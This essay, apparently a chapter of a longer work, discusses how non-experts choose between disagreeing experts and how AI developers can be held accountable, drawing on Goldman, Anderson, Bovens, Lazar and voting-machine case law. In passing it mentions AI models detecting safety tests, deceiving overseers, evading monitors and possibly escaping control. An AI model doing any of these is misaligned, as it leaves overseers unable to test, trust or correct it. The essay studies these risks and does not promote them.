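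A majority can therefore be weaker evidence than a single dissenter. Suppose X has twenty followers who all say "safe", and one independent expert, Z, who is as good as X, says "unsafe". X and the followers together bring the odds that the system is safe to 3 to 1. Experts like Z say "unsafe" of 10% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones, so Z's opinion divides the odds by 7, to 3 to 7. The minister should then think it only 30% likely that the system is safe, although 21 of the 22 experts say it is.

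Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert, Y, can be at least partly independent of the first, X. Y may have separate evidence, for instance from running different tests. Or Y may start from X's reasons but look hard for faults in them, and be ready to disagree if there are any. The minister can ask Y whether Y tested the system or read X's report, and when Y last disagreed with X. She can use the answers without understanding the tests.

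But experts can be dependent without ever having met. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. An onlooker who learns that one of them thinks a chicken is male should be 90% confident that it is. If all the others say the same, she should still be 90% confident, since she could have predicted that they would agree. These chicken-sexers may decide for themselves, but they don't have different perspectives. Wright separates these two kinds of independence and argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely.

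If fifty teams run the same safety test on a model that can recognise it, their agreement is little more evidence than one team's result, because the same flaw could affect them all.

### Can followers count after all?

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects to the principle behind Goldman's result, that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with weather forecasts. Some people who could never forecast the weather are good judges of forecasters. Coady calls this ability to recognise experts meta-expertise. If many sensible people rely on one forecaster because they know her record, their reliance is evidence that she is good, even though they only repeat what she says. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science.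 Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of global warming from a few colleagues, their agreement should still count, because they know which colleagues are competent.

Coady is right about these followers, but Goldman's proof is about a different kind. Suppose the minister thinks there is an even chance that X is competent, with the numbers above, and an even chance that X is incompetent and says "safe" 60% of the time whether or not the system is safe. X's verdict of "safe" then multiplies her odds that the system is safe by only 0.75/0.45, or about 1.7. Y, who never looks at the system, then endorses X's verdict. Y is a good judge of people, and endorses competent experts 90% of the time and incompetent ones 30% of the time. Together, X's verdict and Y's endorsement multiply her odds by 0.495/0.225, or 2.2.

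So Y has added something, but Y also passes Goldman's test. When X says "safe", Y endorses this with probability 0.66 if the system is safe and 0.5 if it isn't, because X is more likely to be competent when X is right. Coady has shown that someone who looks like a mere follower may not be one, and the formula gives the correct result in this case.

The example also shows that such followers can add little. However many of them endorse X, they can at most convince the minister that X is competent, and then X's word counts for 3 to 1, as before. For stronger evidence, she needs someone who has examined the system.

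Barnett makes a related point in reply to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who holds that a follower's opinion counts if the follower has thought critically about whom to follow. A student might check that his neighbour is good at logic and plan to copy her answers. His good opinion of her is evidence that her answers are right. If he then falls ill and misses the exam, we still have that evidence, so his copying would have added nothing to it. In the same way, a thousand signatures on an open letter may show that its authors are well respected, but they add little other evidence about the system. If most people signed because others had, the signatures may not even show that the authors are respected.

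### Anderson's criteria, and where they run out

Goldman's problem matters to democracies because citizens vote on policies whose scientific basis they can't assess. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asked whether this makes the policies illegitimate. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, answers that it does not, as long as citizens can reliably judge which scientists to trust and what those scientists agree on. She gives criteria for three judgements:

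- **Expertise.** As Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, summarises it, Anderson ranks people by training and standing. A doctorate counts for more than a first degree, an active researcher for more than someone who merely holds a doctorate, and a winner of major grants and awards for more again.
- **Honesty.** Grundmann lists Anderson's warning signs, which include past fraud, misrepresenting opponents, picking only the favourable evidence and avoiding peer review.
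- **Consensus.** Citizens should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, and give that agreement great weight.

Anderson applied these criteria to global warming and found that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily use them. But surveys showed a gap between scientists' conclusions and public beliefs, so an easy test had not been enough to bring the public to agree with scientists.

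Ranking specialists by their training works less well for AI than for climate science, because even a distinguished professor may lack access to a commercial model's training data. A minister deciding which specialists to believe needs to ask what each one has been able to examine, as well as what they have studied.

C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, raises the deeper difficulty that in some fields, which he calls cognitive islands, only an expert can recognise an expert. Outsiders can't judge these experts by results, as they can when a bridge stands or a patient recovers. A beginner with poor judgement may choose poor teachers, whose lessons make the judgement worse, and nothing outside the field will reveal the mistake. *Expertise in the Time of COVID-19* adds that a field's isolation is a matter of degree. Someone who doesn't understand mortgages can ask a friend in banking to explain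 one, but the further a field is from ordinary knowledge, the harder it is to find such a friend.

Non-specialists can check some of what AI specialists claim, but not all of it. Hospitals can eventually see whether a program finds tumours. Outsiders can't see whether a model would deceive its overseers if it had the chance until it does so and someone notices. A minister can therefore rely on visible results where they exist and, for some of the other claims, consult experts in related fields. A medical statistician can judge whether a trial was large enough, and a computer security engineer can judge whether a company has given a model too much access to its network, though neither could build the model.

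Levy is more pessimistic than Nguyen and thinks philosophers should give up on the novice/two-expert problem. Levy argues that people use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's mainly to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. Those who doubt climate science also look for credentials, and they found Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They also accuse climate scientists of groupthink. To judge that charge, a novice would have to know how much scientists in the field should rely on one another, which takes expertise. Where a criterion gives a clear answer, people have usually applied it already, so the disputes that last are those where the criteria don't help. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also denies that the public is equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

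Levy's argument is strongest for old disputes, in which each side has had decades to learn how to look credible. It is weaker for new ones, in which nobody may yet have asked the experts who ran which tests or who pays them. A minister can also act without deciding which side is right. If the evidence lowers her confidence that a system is safe from 75% to 60%, that may be reason enough to order another trial before the hospitals buy it.

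### How well people choose in experiments

A 1973 experiment shows how easily people can mistake style for knowledge. Donald Naftulin and colleagues hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron Fox, and had him lecture on the use of game theory in medical education. The actor knew nothing about the subject, and his talk was full of contradictions and invented words. The 55 psychiatrists, educators and other professionals who saw it, live or on tape, mostly rated it favourably. They had no expert to compare him with, so the experiment tested whether people can spot a fraud, not whether they can choose between rival experts.

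In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tested a situation closer to Goldman's problem. They asked judges hard questions about a story the judges had not read. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers, one of them correct, and could reveal short passages from the text. The judges chose correctly 84% of the time. When they heard only one adviser, whom the researchers assigned the wrong answer half the time, they chose correctly 74% of the time. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

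So non-experts can choose between experts quite well, and hearing both sides helps. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The judges could be sure that the quoted passages were genuine, and the story contained the answer. By quoting it, the debaters could turn part of what Goldman calls an esoteric argument, which only experts can assess, into an exoteric one, which non-experts can check. Specialists who disagree about what AI systems will do in five years have no text that contains the answer.

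Track records can mislead even when everyone can see them. Huang tested this with a computer simulation in *Track Records*. The simulated scientists each toss the same biased coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads. They publish a prediction before each toss, so everyone's record is public and accurate. In one version they learn only from their own tosses, while in the other they also move towards the opinions of those with the best records so far.

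Averaged over 600 runs, listening to the apparent experts made the group less accurate and weakened the link between a scientist's accuracy and the attention they received. Early on, some scientists had good records by luck. Others copied them, opinions converged, and then nobody could tell from the records who was good and who was merely lucky. When the scientists waited until the 51st toss before listening to anyone, their accuracy improved greatly. Having half of them choose advisers at random helped a little.

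Real scientists share data and arguments as well as conclusions, so a real community might recover where Huang's did not. But the warning applies to any young field in which a few people become famous for early successes.

### A dispute about AI risk

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Since 2023, Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. LeCun has dismissed this fear as far-fetched, arguing that language models lack abilities that a dangerous system would need. A minister might have to decide which of them to believe.

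Other experts' appraisals help her set aside the many confident commentators who have never trained or tested a model, but not choose among these three, because all of them have the same prize and would be near the top of Anderson's ranking.

Non-specialists can't judge most of the arguments about whether AI could lead to catastrophe, such as the claim that a network trained to predict text could come to pursue goals of its own. They can check some of the facts that each side relies on. For example, models have attacked real computer systems, so non-specialists can see that anyone who still says models only produce text is wrong. But a skilled sceptic can accept that these attacks happened and still deny that they lead to catastrophe, and judging that disagreement again takes specialist knowledge.

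Their track records are mixed. All three worked on neural networks for decades while most of their colleagues thought the approach a dead end. That is an impressive success, but because they share it, it doesn't help a non-specialist choose between them. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists. In 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text alone would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. Hinton expected too much of AI and LeCun too little, and neither prediction was about losing control of it. Goldman's method also works poorly for predictions of catastrophe, because by the time non-specialists can check one, it is too late to use the answer.

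A non-specialist could ask both sides for dated predictions about smaller events on which they disagree, such as whether a model will evade its monitors in a given kind of test by next summer. A few predictions may be enough. Suppose the better-informed side wins 70% of such questions, and the questions are independent. If one side leads by 7 to 3 after ten questions, then starting from even odds, the odds that it is the better informed are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. She must choose the two sides beforehand, though, because some people will do well by luck and may get public attention for it. If a hundred people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about three of them will get all five right. Success on small questions is also only indirect evidence about the large one.

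Everyone in the dispute has some stake in it. LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, which sells AI, and then co-founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, which removed one conflict of interest, but his reputation and Bengio's are now tied to their warnings. Bengio also leads a nonprofit whose donors share the worry. If the minister ignored everyone with a stake, she would have almost nobody left who knew the subject.

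A non-specialist can judge a specialist's claim better by asking how likely the specialist would be to make it even if it were false. Suppose a company's scientist would call its system safe with probability 0.95 if it is safe and 0.8 if it isn't. If she starts from even odds, hearing "safe" moves her only to about 1.2 to 1 that the system is safe. Hearing "unsafe" moves her to 4 to 1 that it is unsafe, because the scientist would say that with probability 0.05 if the system is safe and 0.2 if it isn't. An admission against interest can therefore be strong evidence even from a biased source. A general warning that AI is dangerous may not count as one, because it can make a company's product sound powerful or encourage rules that burden its smaller rivals. A company does act against its interest when it reports that its own model failed a test and delays selling it.

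Agreement within either camp is weak evidence, because its members read the same papers and often work together. Scientists have no consensus on this question, and much of the relevant research takes place inside companies that decide what to publish. Grundmann's advice to follow the scientific consensus, though good where science works as it should, is therefore hard to apply here. Agreement across the camps is much better evidence, since people with opposed views and interests are less likely to make the same mistakes. LeCun has argued for years that nobody can make language models of the present design reliably controllable. Hinton and Bengio also think that nobody yet knows how to control such systems as they grow more capable. They disagree with LeCun largely about how powerful these systems can become. The minister therefore doesn't need to decide who is right about extinction before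 refusing to let a language model run a hospital's drug supply unsupervised.

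## What accountability requires, and whether explanation provides it

A minister can choose her specialists carefully and still buy a program that harms patients. If nobody has to answer for the harm, she and the company that sold the program have little reason to do better next time. Accountability can also help prevent harm, because people who expect hard questions tend to take more care.

### Answering to a forum

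The usual definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the European Union. It describes a relationship between an actor, such as a company or an official, and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

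Suppose the scan reader misses tumours at one hospital, and the company posts an apology on its website. The apology doesn't make the company accountable, because the company chose what to say and nobody could question it. If the hospital's managers can demand a meeting and question the company, they are a forum. But if they conclude the company was careless and can't cancel the contract, claim damages or even publish their findings, the company still isn't accountable to them. Bovens includes consequences in the definition because an actor who risks nothing is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and another body may impose them. For example, many ombudsmen can only recommend changes, but a parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

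Bovens describes five types of forum. Each would ask something different about the scan reader.

| Type of accountability | Forum | A question it might ask | A possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Parliament, voters | Why did the minister buy one program for every hospital? | She loses her post |
| Legal | Courts | Did the company break a legal duty to this patient? | It pays damages |
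| Administrative | Inspectors, auditors | Do the company's accuracy figures match its records? | A critical report, which others may enforce |
| Professional | A medical tribunal | Should a competent radiologist have caught the error? | She loses her licence |
| Social | Patients' groups | Why did the hospital not tell patients about the program? | Bad publicity |

People often use "accountability" to mean transparency, responsibility or trustworthiness, but a company or official can have any of these without being accountable. A company that publishes a long report on its model's risks is transparent, but it isn't accountable if nobody can make it answer questions about the report. An engineer who left elderly patients out of the scans used to train a program is responsible for the resulting errors, even if nobody ever asks her about them. A minister who had no part in that choice may still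 have to answer to parliament for it. A company that tests its program carefully and reports every fault is trustworthy, even if nobody could have forced it to do so. A careless company under constant inspection is accountable but not trustworthy. Citizens need accountability largely because they can't tell which companies are trustworthy.

A forum also has to decide who should answer. Engineers, managers, hospital officials and the radiologist all had a part in what happened, and an outsider may not be able to tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or every member, or each person according to their contribution. Holding the company to account is usually the most practical option for AI, because the forum doesn't have to work out who made each decision. The program can't take the company's place. As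 Dykstra points out, when an AI agent approves something, nobody is responsible unless people have decided in advance who will be.

### Does ignorance make accountability impossible?

One could argue that none of this can work for advanced AI:

1. To hold a company to account, a forum must be able to judge its conduct.
2. Judging the conduct of a company that builds an AI system requires understanding the system.
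3. Courts, parliaments and voters do not understand these systems.
4. So they cannot hold the companies to account.

The first step follows from Bovens's definition, and the third is largely true, but the second is weak. If it were right, judges who couldn't perform an operation could never decide whether a surgeon was negligent, and even a tribunal of the world's best AI researchers could not judge an AI company, since they understand its systems only in part. In practice, forums have at least three ways to judge conduct without understanding the technology, though each leaves something out.

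A judge can assess an AI system by its outcomes. Suppose a company promised that its program catches 90% of tumours, and a hospital finds that it caught only 80 of the last 100. If the promise were true, a result this bad would turn up only about once in 500 such samples. The judge can see from this that something is wrong without knowing what a neural network is. If the company replies that this hospital's patients are unusual, the judge can ask whether it warned the hospital about such patients.

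However, outcomes depend partly on luck. If a company releases a system with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, a forum that looks only at outcomes will find nothing to criticise nine times out of ten, and otherwise can act only after the disaster. Some outcomes are also impossible to observe. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the example of a program that predicts that a defendant will be rearrested if released. If the judge therefore keeps him in jail, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

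The law can go further and impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for any harm its product causes, whether or not the company was careless. The court then needs to know only that the product caused the harm, and the company has a reason to guard against dangers that no outsider can see. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so strict liability is a weak deterrent against harms large enough to bankrupt it.

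Forums can also judge by procedure, meaning what people did, what they knew and which rules they followed. In the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, for example, an automated system looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took each person's yearly income and assumed that they had earned it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing. She would then have to repay benefits she was entitled to.

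A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this method was unlawful. To judge the officials and ministers involved, the commission needed to know who had received the warning and what they did next, which it could learn without understanding any complicated software.

Checking that a company followed its procedure does not show whether the procedure was any good. A forum can confirm that the company ran every safety test it had promised, but not that those tests would have caught the danger. Older industries have settled standards, and a court can ask whether a company met them. AI developers change their methods so quickly that last year's good practice may be useless this year, for instance because newer models can detect when they are being tested.

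Third, the forum can use its own experts or the findings of an independent audit. Experts can tell a court whether the tests were adequate and whether the company should have foreseen the fault. But the court must choose its experts well, which is hard for a novice, and the experts need access to the system. The forum may also leave them to decide questions that aren't technical. A statistician can estimate that a program will miss three more tumours in every thousand scans but halve the waiting time. Patients and their representatives should decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

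So the second step of the argument is false, but a weaker version holds. To judge a company's conduct fully, a forum needs specialists who are independent of the company and understand its system well enough to say whether its makers took reasonable care. It follows that accountability fails wherever a forum can't find such specialists or get them access. This may well happen with a secretive company at the frontier of AI.

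Sometimes no specialist can say why a system failed, but the forum can still judge the decision to release it. A company that sells a system it doesn't fully understand has chosen to do so, and a court can ask what the company knew about the gaps in its understanding, whom it told and what precautions it took.

### A right to an explanation

Under Bovens's definition, the actor owes an explanation to the forum. Some philosophers think that the people affected by a decision should get one too. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) makes the best-known case for this. One of its examples is IMPACT, a program that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate teachers and help decide whom to fire. The formula was complex and secret, and the dismissed teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

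Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes. This ability matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. A teacher who doesn't know what IMPACT measures can't object to the measure, improve her score, or show that the score is wrong. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to an explanation because they need one to protect this interest and decision-makers can provide it without too great a burden.

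Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that giving people evidence that something has gone wrong may not be enough, though it is often easier than giving them an explanation. Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs and was rejected each time after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be unlawful discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would not have known what to make of the same evidence.

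Vredenburgh asks for a fairly modest explanation. Decision-makers should state the main rules, the reasons for them, and what people can generally do to satisfy the rules, but they need not trace how the software reached each result. This level of explanation was enough in the Robodebt case, where people could correct mistaken debts once they knew about the income averaging, even without details of their own case.

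A neural network's decisions are harder to explain because there may be no simple rule to state. An accurate account may be too complicated for the people who need it, while a simple one may be wrong. Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that cited "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document was missing. An adviser can help with such problems and, after seeing many cases, can also notice unfair patterns that no single claimant would. If a system is still too opaque for people to learn how to comply, Vredenburgh would forbid its use in high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold entitlements.

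This proposal depends heavily on the free experts. A claimant with a good adviser and a fair appeal can manage without understanding the system, but an explanation is often of little use to someone who has neither. For complex AI, then, a right to an explanation is partly a right to a specialist who works for the claimant. A state can train caseworkers in the benefit rules, but recruiting enough people who can examine a commercial AI model would be much harder.

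Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that no such right exists for most decisions and most kinds of explanation. According to a summary by MINT Research (2025), a philosophy group, they think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their view is plausible where people have other remedies. Someone refused a loan by one bank may be better off applying to another with different criteria than studying the first bank's reasons. The view is much less plausible where a single office decides. A woman told to repay her benefits has no other welfare office to go to, and she can't tell whether to appeal unless she knows the rule behind the demand.

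### Explanation as a condition of legitimate power

Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, and only partly to the individuals they make decisions about. He is concerned with AI that governments and large platforms use to govern people, for instance by deciding who gets a visa or which posts to remove.

Lazar holds that good results alone don't justify power over others. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide, which in a democracy comes from the citizens' authorisation. Citizens can't limit power or withdraw their authorisation if they can't tell how officials use that power. Lazar therefore proposes a publicity requirement, under which a reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine that those who govern her do so legitimately and with proper authority. To meet this requirement, those who govern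 must be able to explain their decisions.

Lazar gives the example of a town that wants 100 new constables to stop people from littering. It picks them by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders you to pick up some litter. The constable really did win the draw, but he has no way to show it. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority over you.

Like Vredenburgh, Lazar doesn't ask for a detailed technical account of the model. Officials should be able to say:

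- which rules the system applies and what data it uses
- whether it treats similar cases alike
- whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result
- which people made the decisions behind it, and who authorised them

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, which is the point of London's comparison with lithium. Lazar replies that the subjects of a wise and kind dictator still have good reason to overthrow him. He also thinks medicine is a special case. Doctors can test a treatment in trials, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get better. Governments that use AI to decide on bail or benefits often can't run such trials, and their interests may conflict with those of the people affected.

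If this is right, Lazar and London disagree less than they seem to. A program that helps a doctor read a scan needs good evidence that it works, while one that decides who gets benefits also needs an explanation.

A reasonably competent citizen can see what is wrong with averaging someone's income over a year, but she can't check for herself whether a neural network treats similar applicants alike. At best she can read a report that it does, and then she depends on whoever tested the network. If Lazar's requirement allows this, citizens need some way of knowing that the testers are competent and honest. If it doesn't, governments would have to give up many modern AI systems. Germany's constitutional court applied a similar standard to elections in 2009, when it ruled that voters must be able to check the essential steps without technical knowledge.

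### When disclosure fails

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has warned since her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that disclosing information is not the same as communicating it. Information helps people decide whom to trust only if they can understand and assess it. An organisation can publish a great deal and still leave its readers uninformed or misled. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page document on risks. As Lazar notes, these contained valuable details, but OpenAI would not say what data it had used to train the model. Someone who read both documents would still have been unable to judge whether the data were suitable.

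The best reply is that most people never need to read such documents. A few academics, journalists and rival companies can read them and raise the alarm, and that possibility makes companies more careful about what they write. This is a good reason to publish. But O'Neill's condition then applies to these readers, who need enough information to assess the company's statements, and the public needs some reason to believe these readers.

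In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen worries that making experts justify every decision to outsiders can waste their expertise. Experts often have good reasons that only other experts can appreciate, so they may stop making decisions whose justification outsiders couldn't follow. Suppose a company's safety researchers read hundreds of a model's answers and suspect that something is subtly wrong with it, though it passes every test. If the board accepts only test scores as grounds for a delay, the researchers will learn to keep such worries to themselves.

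One reply is to have experts answer to other experts, as doctors do in a medical tribunal. This lets experts keep using reasons that outsiders can't follow. But AI has few specialists, and many of them work for the companies concerned or hope to. Nguyen himself accepts that transparency is sometimes worth its drawbacks, because outsiders also need protection from biased or corrupt experts.

A company could let its researchers delay a release for a few weeks on a hunch, but go ahead with the release only when there is evidence that outsiders can inspect. An unnecessary delay usually does much less harm than a dangerous release. The company could also record each hunch and check later how often it was right. Outsiders could then judge the researchers by their record, even without understanding the reasons behind their hunches.

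### What explanations do to people who lack expertise

The purpose of giving a forum an explanation is to help it notice when something has gone wrong. Several experiments have tested whether explanations do this or make people overestimate their understanding.

In 2016, the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena, such as rocks that glow. Some read that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon, and others that scientists could not yet explain it. Neither group received an explanation, but the first group rated their own understanding higher. The effect disappeared when participants read that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so people seem to count knowledge as partly their own when they could access it. A member of parliament might feel that she understands an AI system because the company's engineers do, and so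 ask fewer questions.

In a 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw exactly how it calculated the price from features such as the number of bathrooms. Those who saw the calculation were better at predicting the output of a model with few features, but worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded people. The model was far simpler than today's AI and its explanation was completely accurate, so false explanations are not the only problem.

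The most relevant recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, with and without help from an AI program. The researchers chose the photographs so that the program was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the program's verdict and confidence level. Others also got a heat map of the important parts of the picture, a set of similar pictures, or a plain-language explanation written by a language model.

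| Type of help | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Plain-language explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The plain-language explanations helped most overall, but only because they made people more likely to follow the program whether it was right or wrong, and it was usually right. In one example, the program labeled a harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match. This sounds like a good reason to someone who doesn't know that harmless moles can be uneven too.

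A patient who uses an accurate program at home may therefore be better off with the explanation. But a court mostly sees cases in which something may have gone wrong. If the program was wrong in half of them and judges reacted as these participants did, the explanation would lower their accuracy by about 4 points and the verdict alone by 3, so they would do best to form a view without either.

The 153 primary care physicians whom Xu and colleagues also tested reacted differently. Their task was harder, naming a skin disease from a picture, and their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without help and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. The AI's explanations did not mislead them when it was wrong, but the physicians improved most when they saw its answer without an explanation. Xu, quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, attributes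 the difference to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against it, while non-experts may use the AI's reasons to form their first opinion.

Earlier studies of dermatologists had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations made clinicians trust the AI more and feel surer of their diagnoses, but did not make them significantly more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. Explanations can help people who know enough to question them, but the people who most need help judging an AI system are the least able to do that.

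Many chatbots now show users their chain of thought or a summary of it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this display makes a system look like a careful thinker and encourages people to defer to it, although the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The paper reports no new experiment but reviews several that suggest this. In one study of paediatric care, some participants who saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that the model must know something they didn't. In another study, specific explanations seemed to make clinicians more likely to follow wrong recommendations. Lack and colleagues add that even a faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer may not lead anyone to reject that answer.

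They would discourage people from asking models for their reasons. This seems too strong, because some reasons contain facts that a user can check. If a program's stated reason is that a shadow also appears on last year's scan, the patient can ask her radiologist to look. But people rarely check. Lack and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked through to a source.

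In Xu and colleagues' study, both lay people and doctors did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its answer before giving their own. It may therefore help if a forum asks its members to write down their own view of a case, or at least the questions they want answered, before they read the company's explanation.

### Accountable partial understanding

Dykstra's proposal, published in October 2026, starts from the fact that nobody fully understands these systems. Instead of asking for an explanation that would make an outsider understand one, Dykstra asks organisations to set out what they do and don't know about it, and who answers for the gaps. He calls this accountable partial understanding and gives six conditions for it:

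- The organisation states what each claim about the system covers and what it assumes.
- Others can inspect the evidence for the claim without relying on the system or tool that made it.
- A named person or role is responsible for accepting the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.
- The organisation records what it still doesn't know.
- Each person gets the information in a form that they can act on.
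- The organisation keeps all this up to date as the system changes.

Dykstra suggests listing the unknowns in a register. In the entry for the scan reader, the hospital might write that nobody has tested the program on children, that the hospital will therefore use it only on adults, and that the medical director accepts the risk of occasional mistakes about age until a review in June. A judge can understand this entry without knowing how the program works.

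The second condition rules out the common shortcut of letting an AI agent check its own work. An agent can now write a piece of software, write the tests for it, run them and report that everything passed, but an outsider learns very little from that report. Having a second model check the work doesn't help much if it has the same data, tools and instructions as the first.

The third condition limits whom a company can pick as the accountable person. Dykstra warns against making anyone a "liability sink", someone blamed for a system they can't control. An operator who has ten seconds to approve an AI agent's decision, and sees only the agent's own summary, is in this position. A forum should look instead at whoever designed the job that way.

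A register would make a forum's work easier after something goes wrong. If the harm came from a gap listed in the register, the forum can ask the person who accepted the risk why they did so. If the company knew about the gap but left it out, the forum can punish the concealment. If nobody knew about the gap, the forum will need specialists to help it decide whether the company looked hard enough.

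Nobody has yet shown that the framework works in practice, and Dykstra lists how to measure it as an open problem. He proposes two tests. An auditor could pick a claim about the system and try to trace it to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. The auditor could also change something, such as a software component, and measure how long the organisation takes to notice that its old evidence may no longer apply. Both tests measure how well an organisation keeps track of its knowledge, so an organisation could do well on them while its system remained dangerous.

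Companies also have a reason to keep the register short, since a patient's lawyer could use any entry against them. A law could reduce this problem by punishing companies more heavily for dangers they knew about and left out than for dangers they listed and took reasonable steps to control. But companies might then list thousands of trivial unknowns to be safe, and no judge would find the important ones among them. Someone with enough technical knowledge would still have to read the whole register, pick out the important entries and notice what is missing.

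## Checks that need no specialist knowledge

A citizen needs no technical training to check an election held on paper. She can watch officials empty the ballot box, sort the papers and count them, and if she doubts the total, they can count again in front of her. This is a lay check, a test of a result that a non-specialist can carry out, or observe and understand, without knowing how the system that produced it works. People who have a lay check depend much less on choosing the right specialists, because they can catch some of the specialists' mistakes themselves.

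### The German voting machine case

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people in five states voted on computers from the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only in electronic memory. After voting ended, they added up the votes and could print the totals. Two citizens challenged the use of the machines, and the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2009) agreed that their use had been unconstitutional. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

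The national measurement institute had examined samples of the machines, the interior ministry had approved each type, and local officials or the manufacturer had to confirm before the election that every machine worked. But the ministry refused to show the public the test reports or Nedap's technical documents, saying they contained company secrets.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that tests on a similar Dutch model had shown that someone with a little technical knowledge and brief training could swap its memory chips in under five minutes. The court did not decide whether the German machines met the official security rules, because even a perfectly secure machine would have failed the court's standard if citizens could not see that it had counted correctly.

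Polling staff could compare the number of votes in the machine with the number of people who had voted. If 400 people voted and the machine moved 50 votes from one party to another, the two numbers would still match, and a recount would use the same false record.

The court gave several reasons why official testing could not make up for this. Testing happens long before the vote, and only specialists can judge whether it was done well, so publishing the test reports or even the source code would not have helped much. The court also noted that one fault in a program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery. Above all, citizens hand power to their representatives through elections, and the court thought they should be able to see for themselves that this has been done properly.

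Parliament may allow exceptions for the sake of other constitutional interests. Postal voting is one, because it lets more people take part, although nobody can watch them fill in their ballots at home. The court found no such justification for the Nedap machines. They might prevent some counting errors, but so could a machine that also kept a paper record. Nor were they needed for speed, since officials could usually announce a provisional result within hours without them. The court would accept voting computers that print each vote on paper for the voter to check, as long as officials keep the paper for a recount. It let the 2005 result stand because there was no sign that the machines had miscounted.

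Some voting systems give each voter an encrypted receipt, which she can use later to check that her vote is in the published count. Buchmann and Volkamer point out in *Verifiability in Electronic Voting* that the judgment left open whether she must understand the cryptography or only be able to use the tool that does the check. If she only has to use the tool, she depends on whoever wrote it. This is less worrying if rival parties can each write their own, because she then needs only one of them to be honest and competent enough to report a fraud.

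### Checking the result instead of the machine

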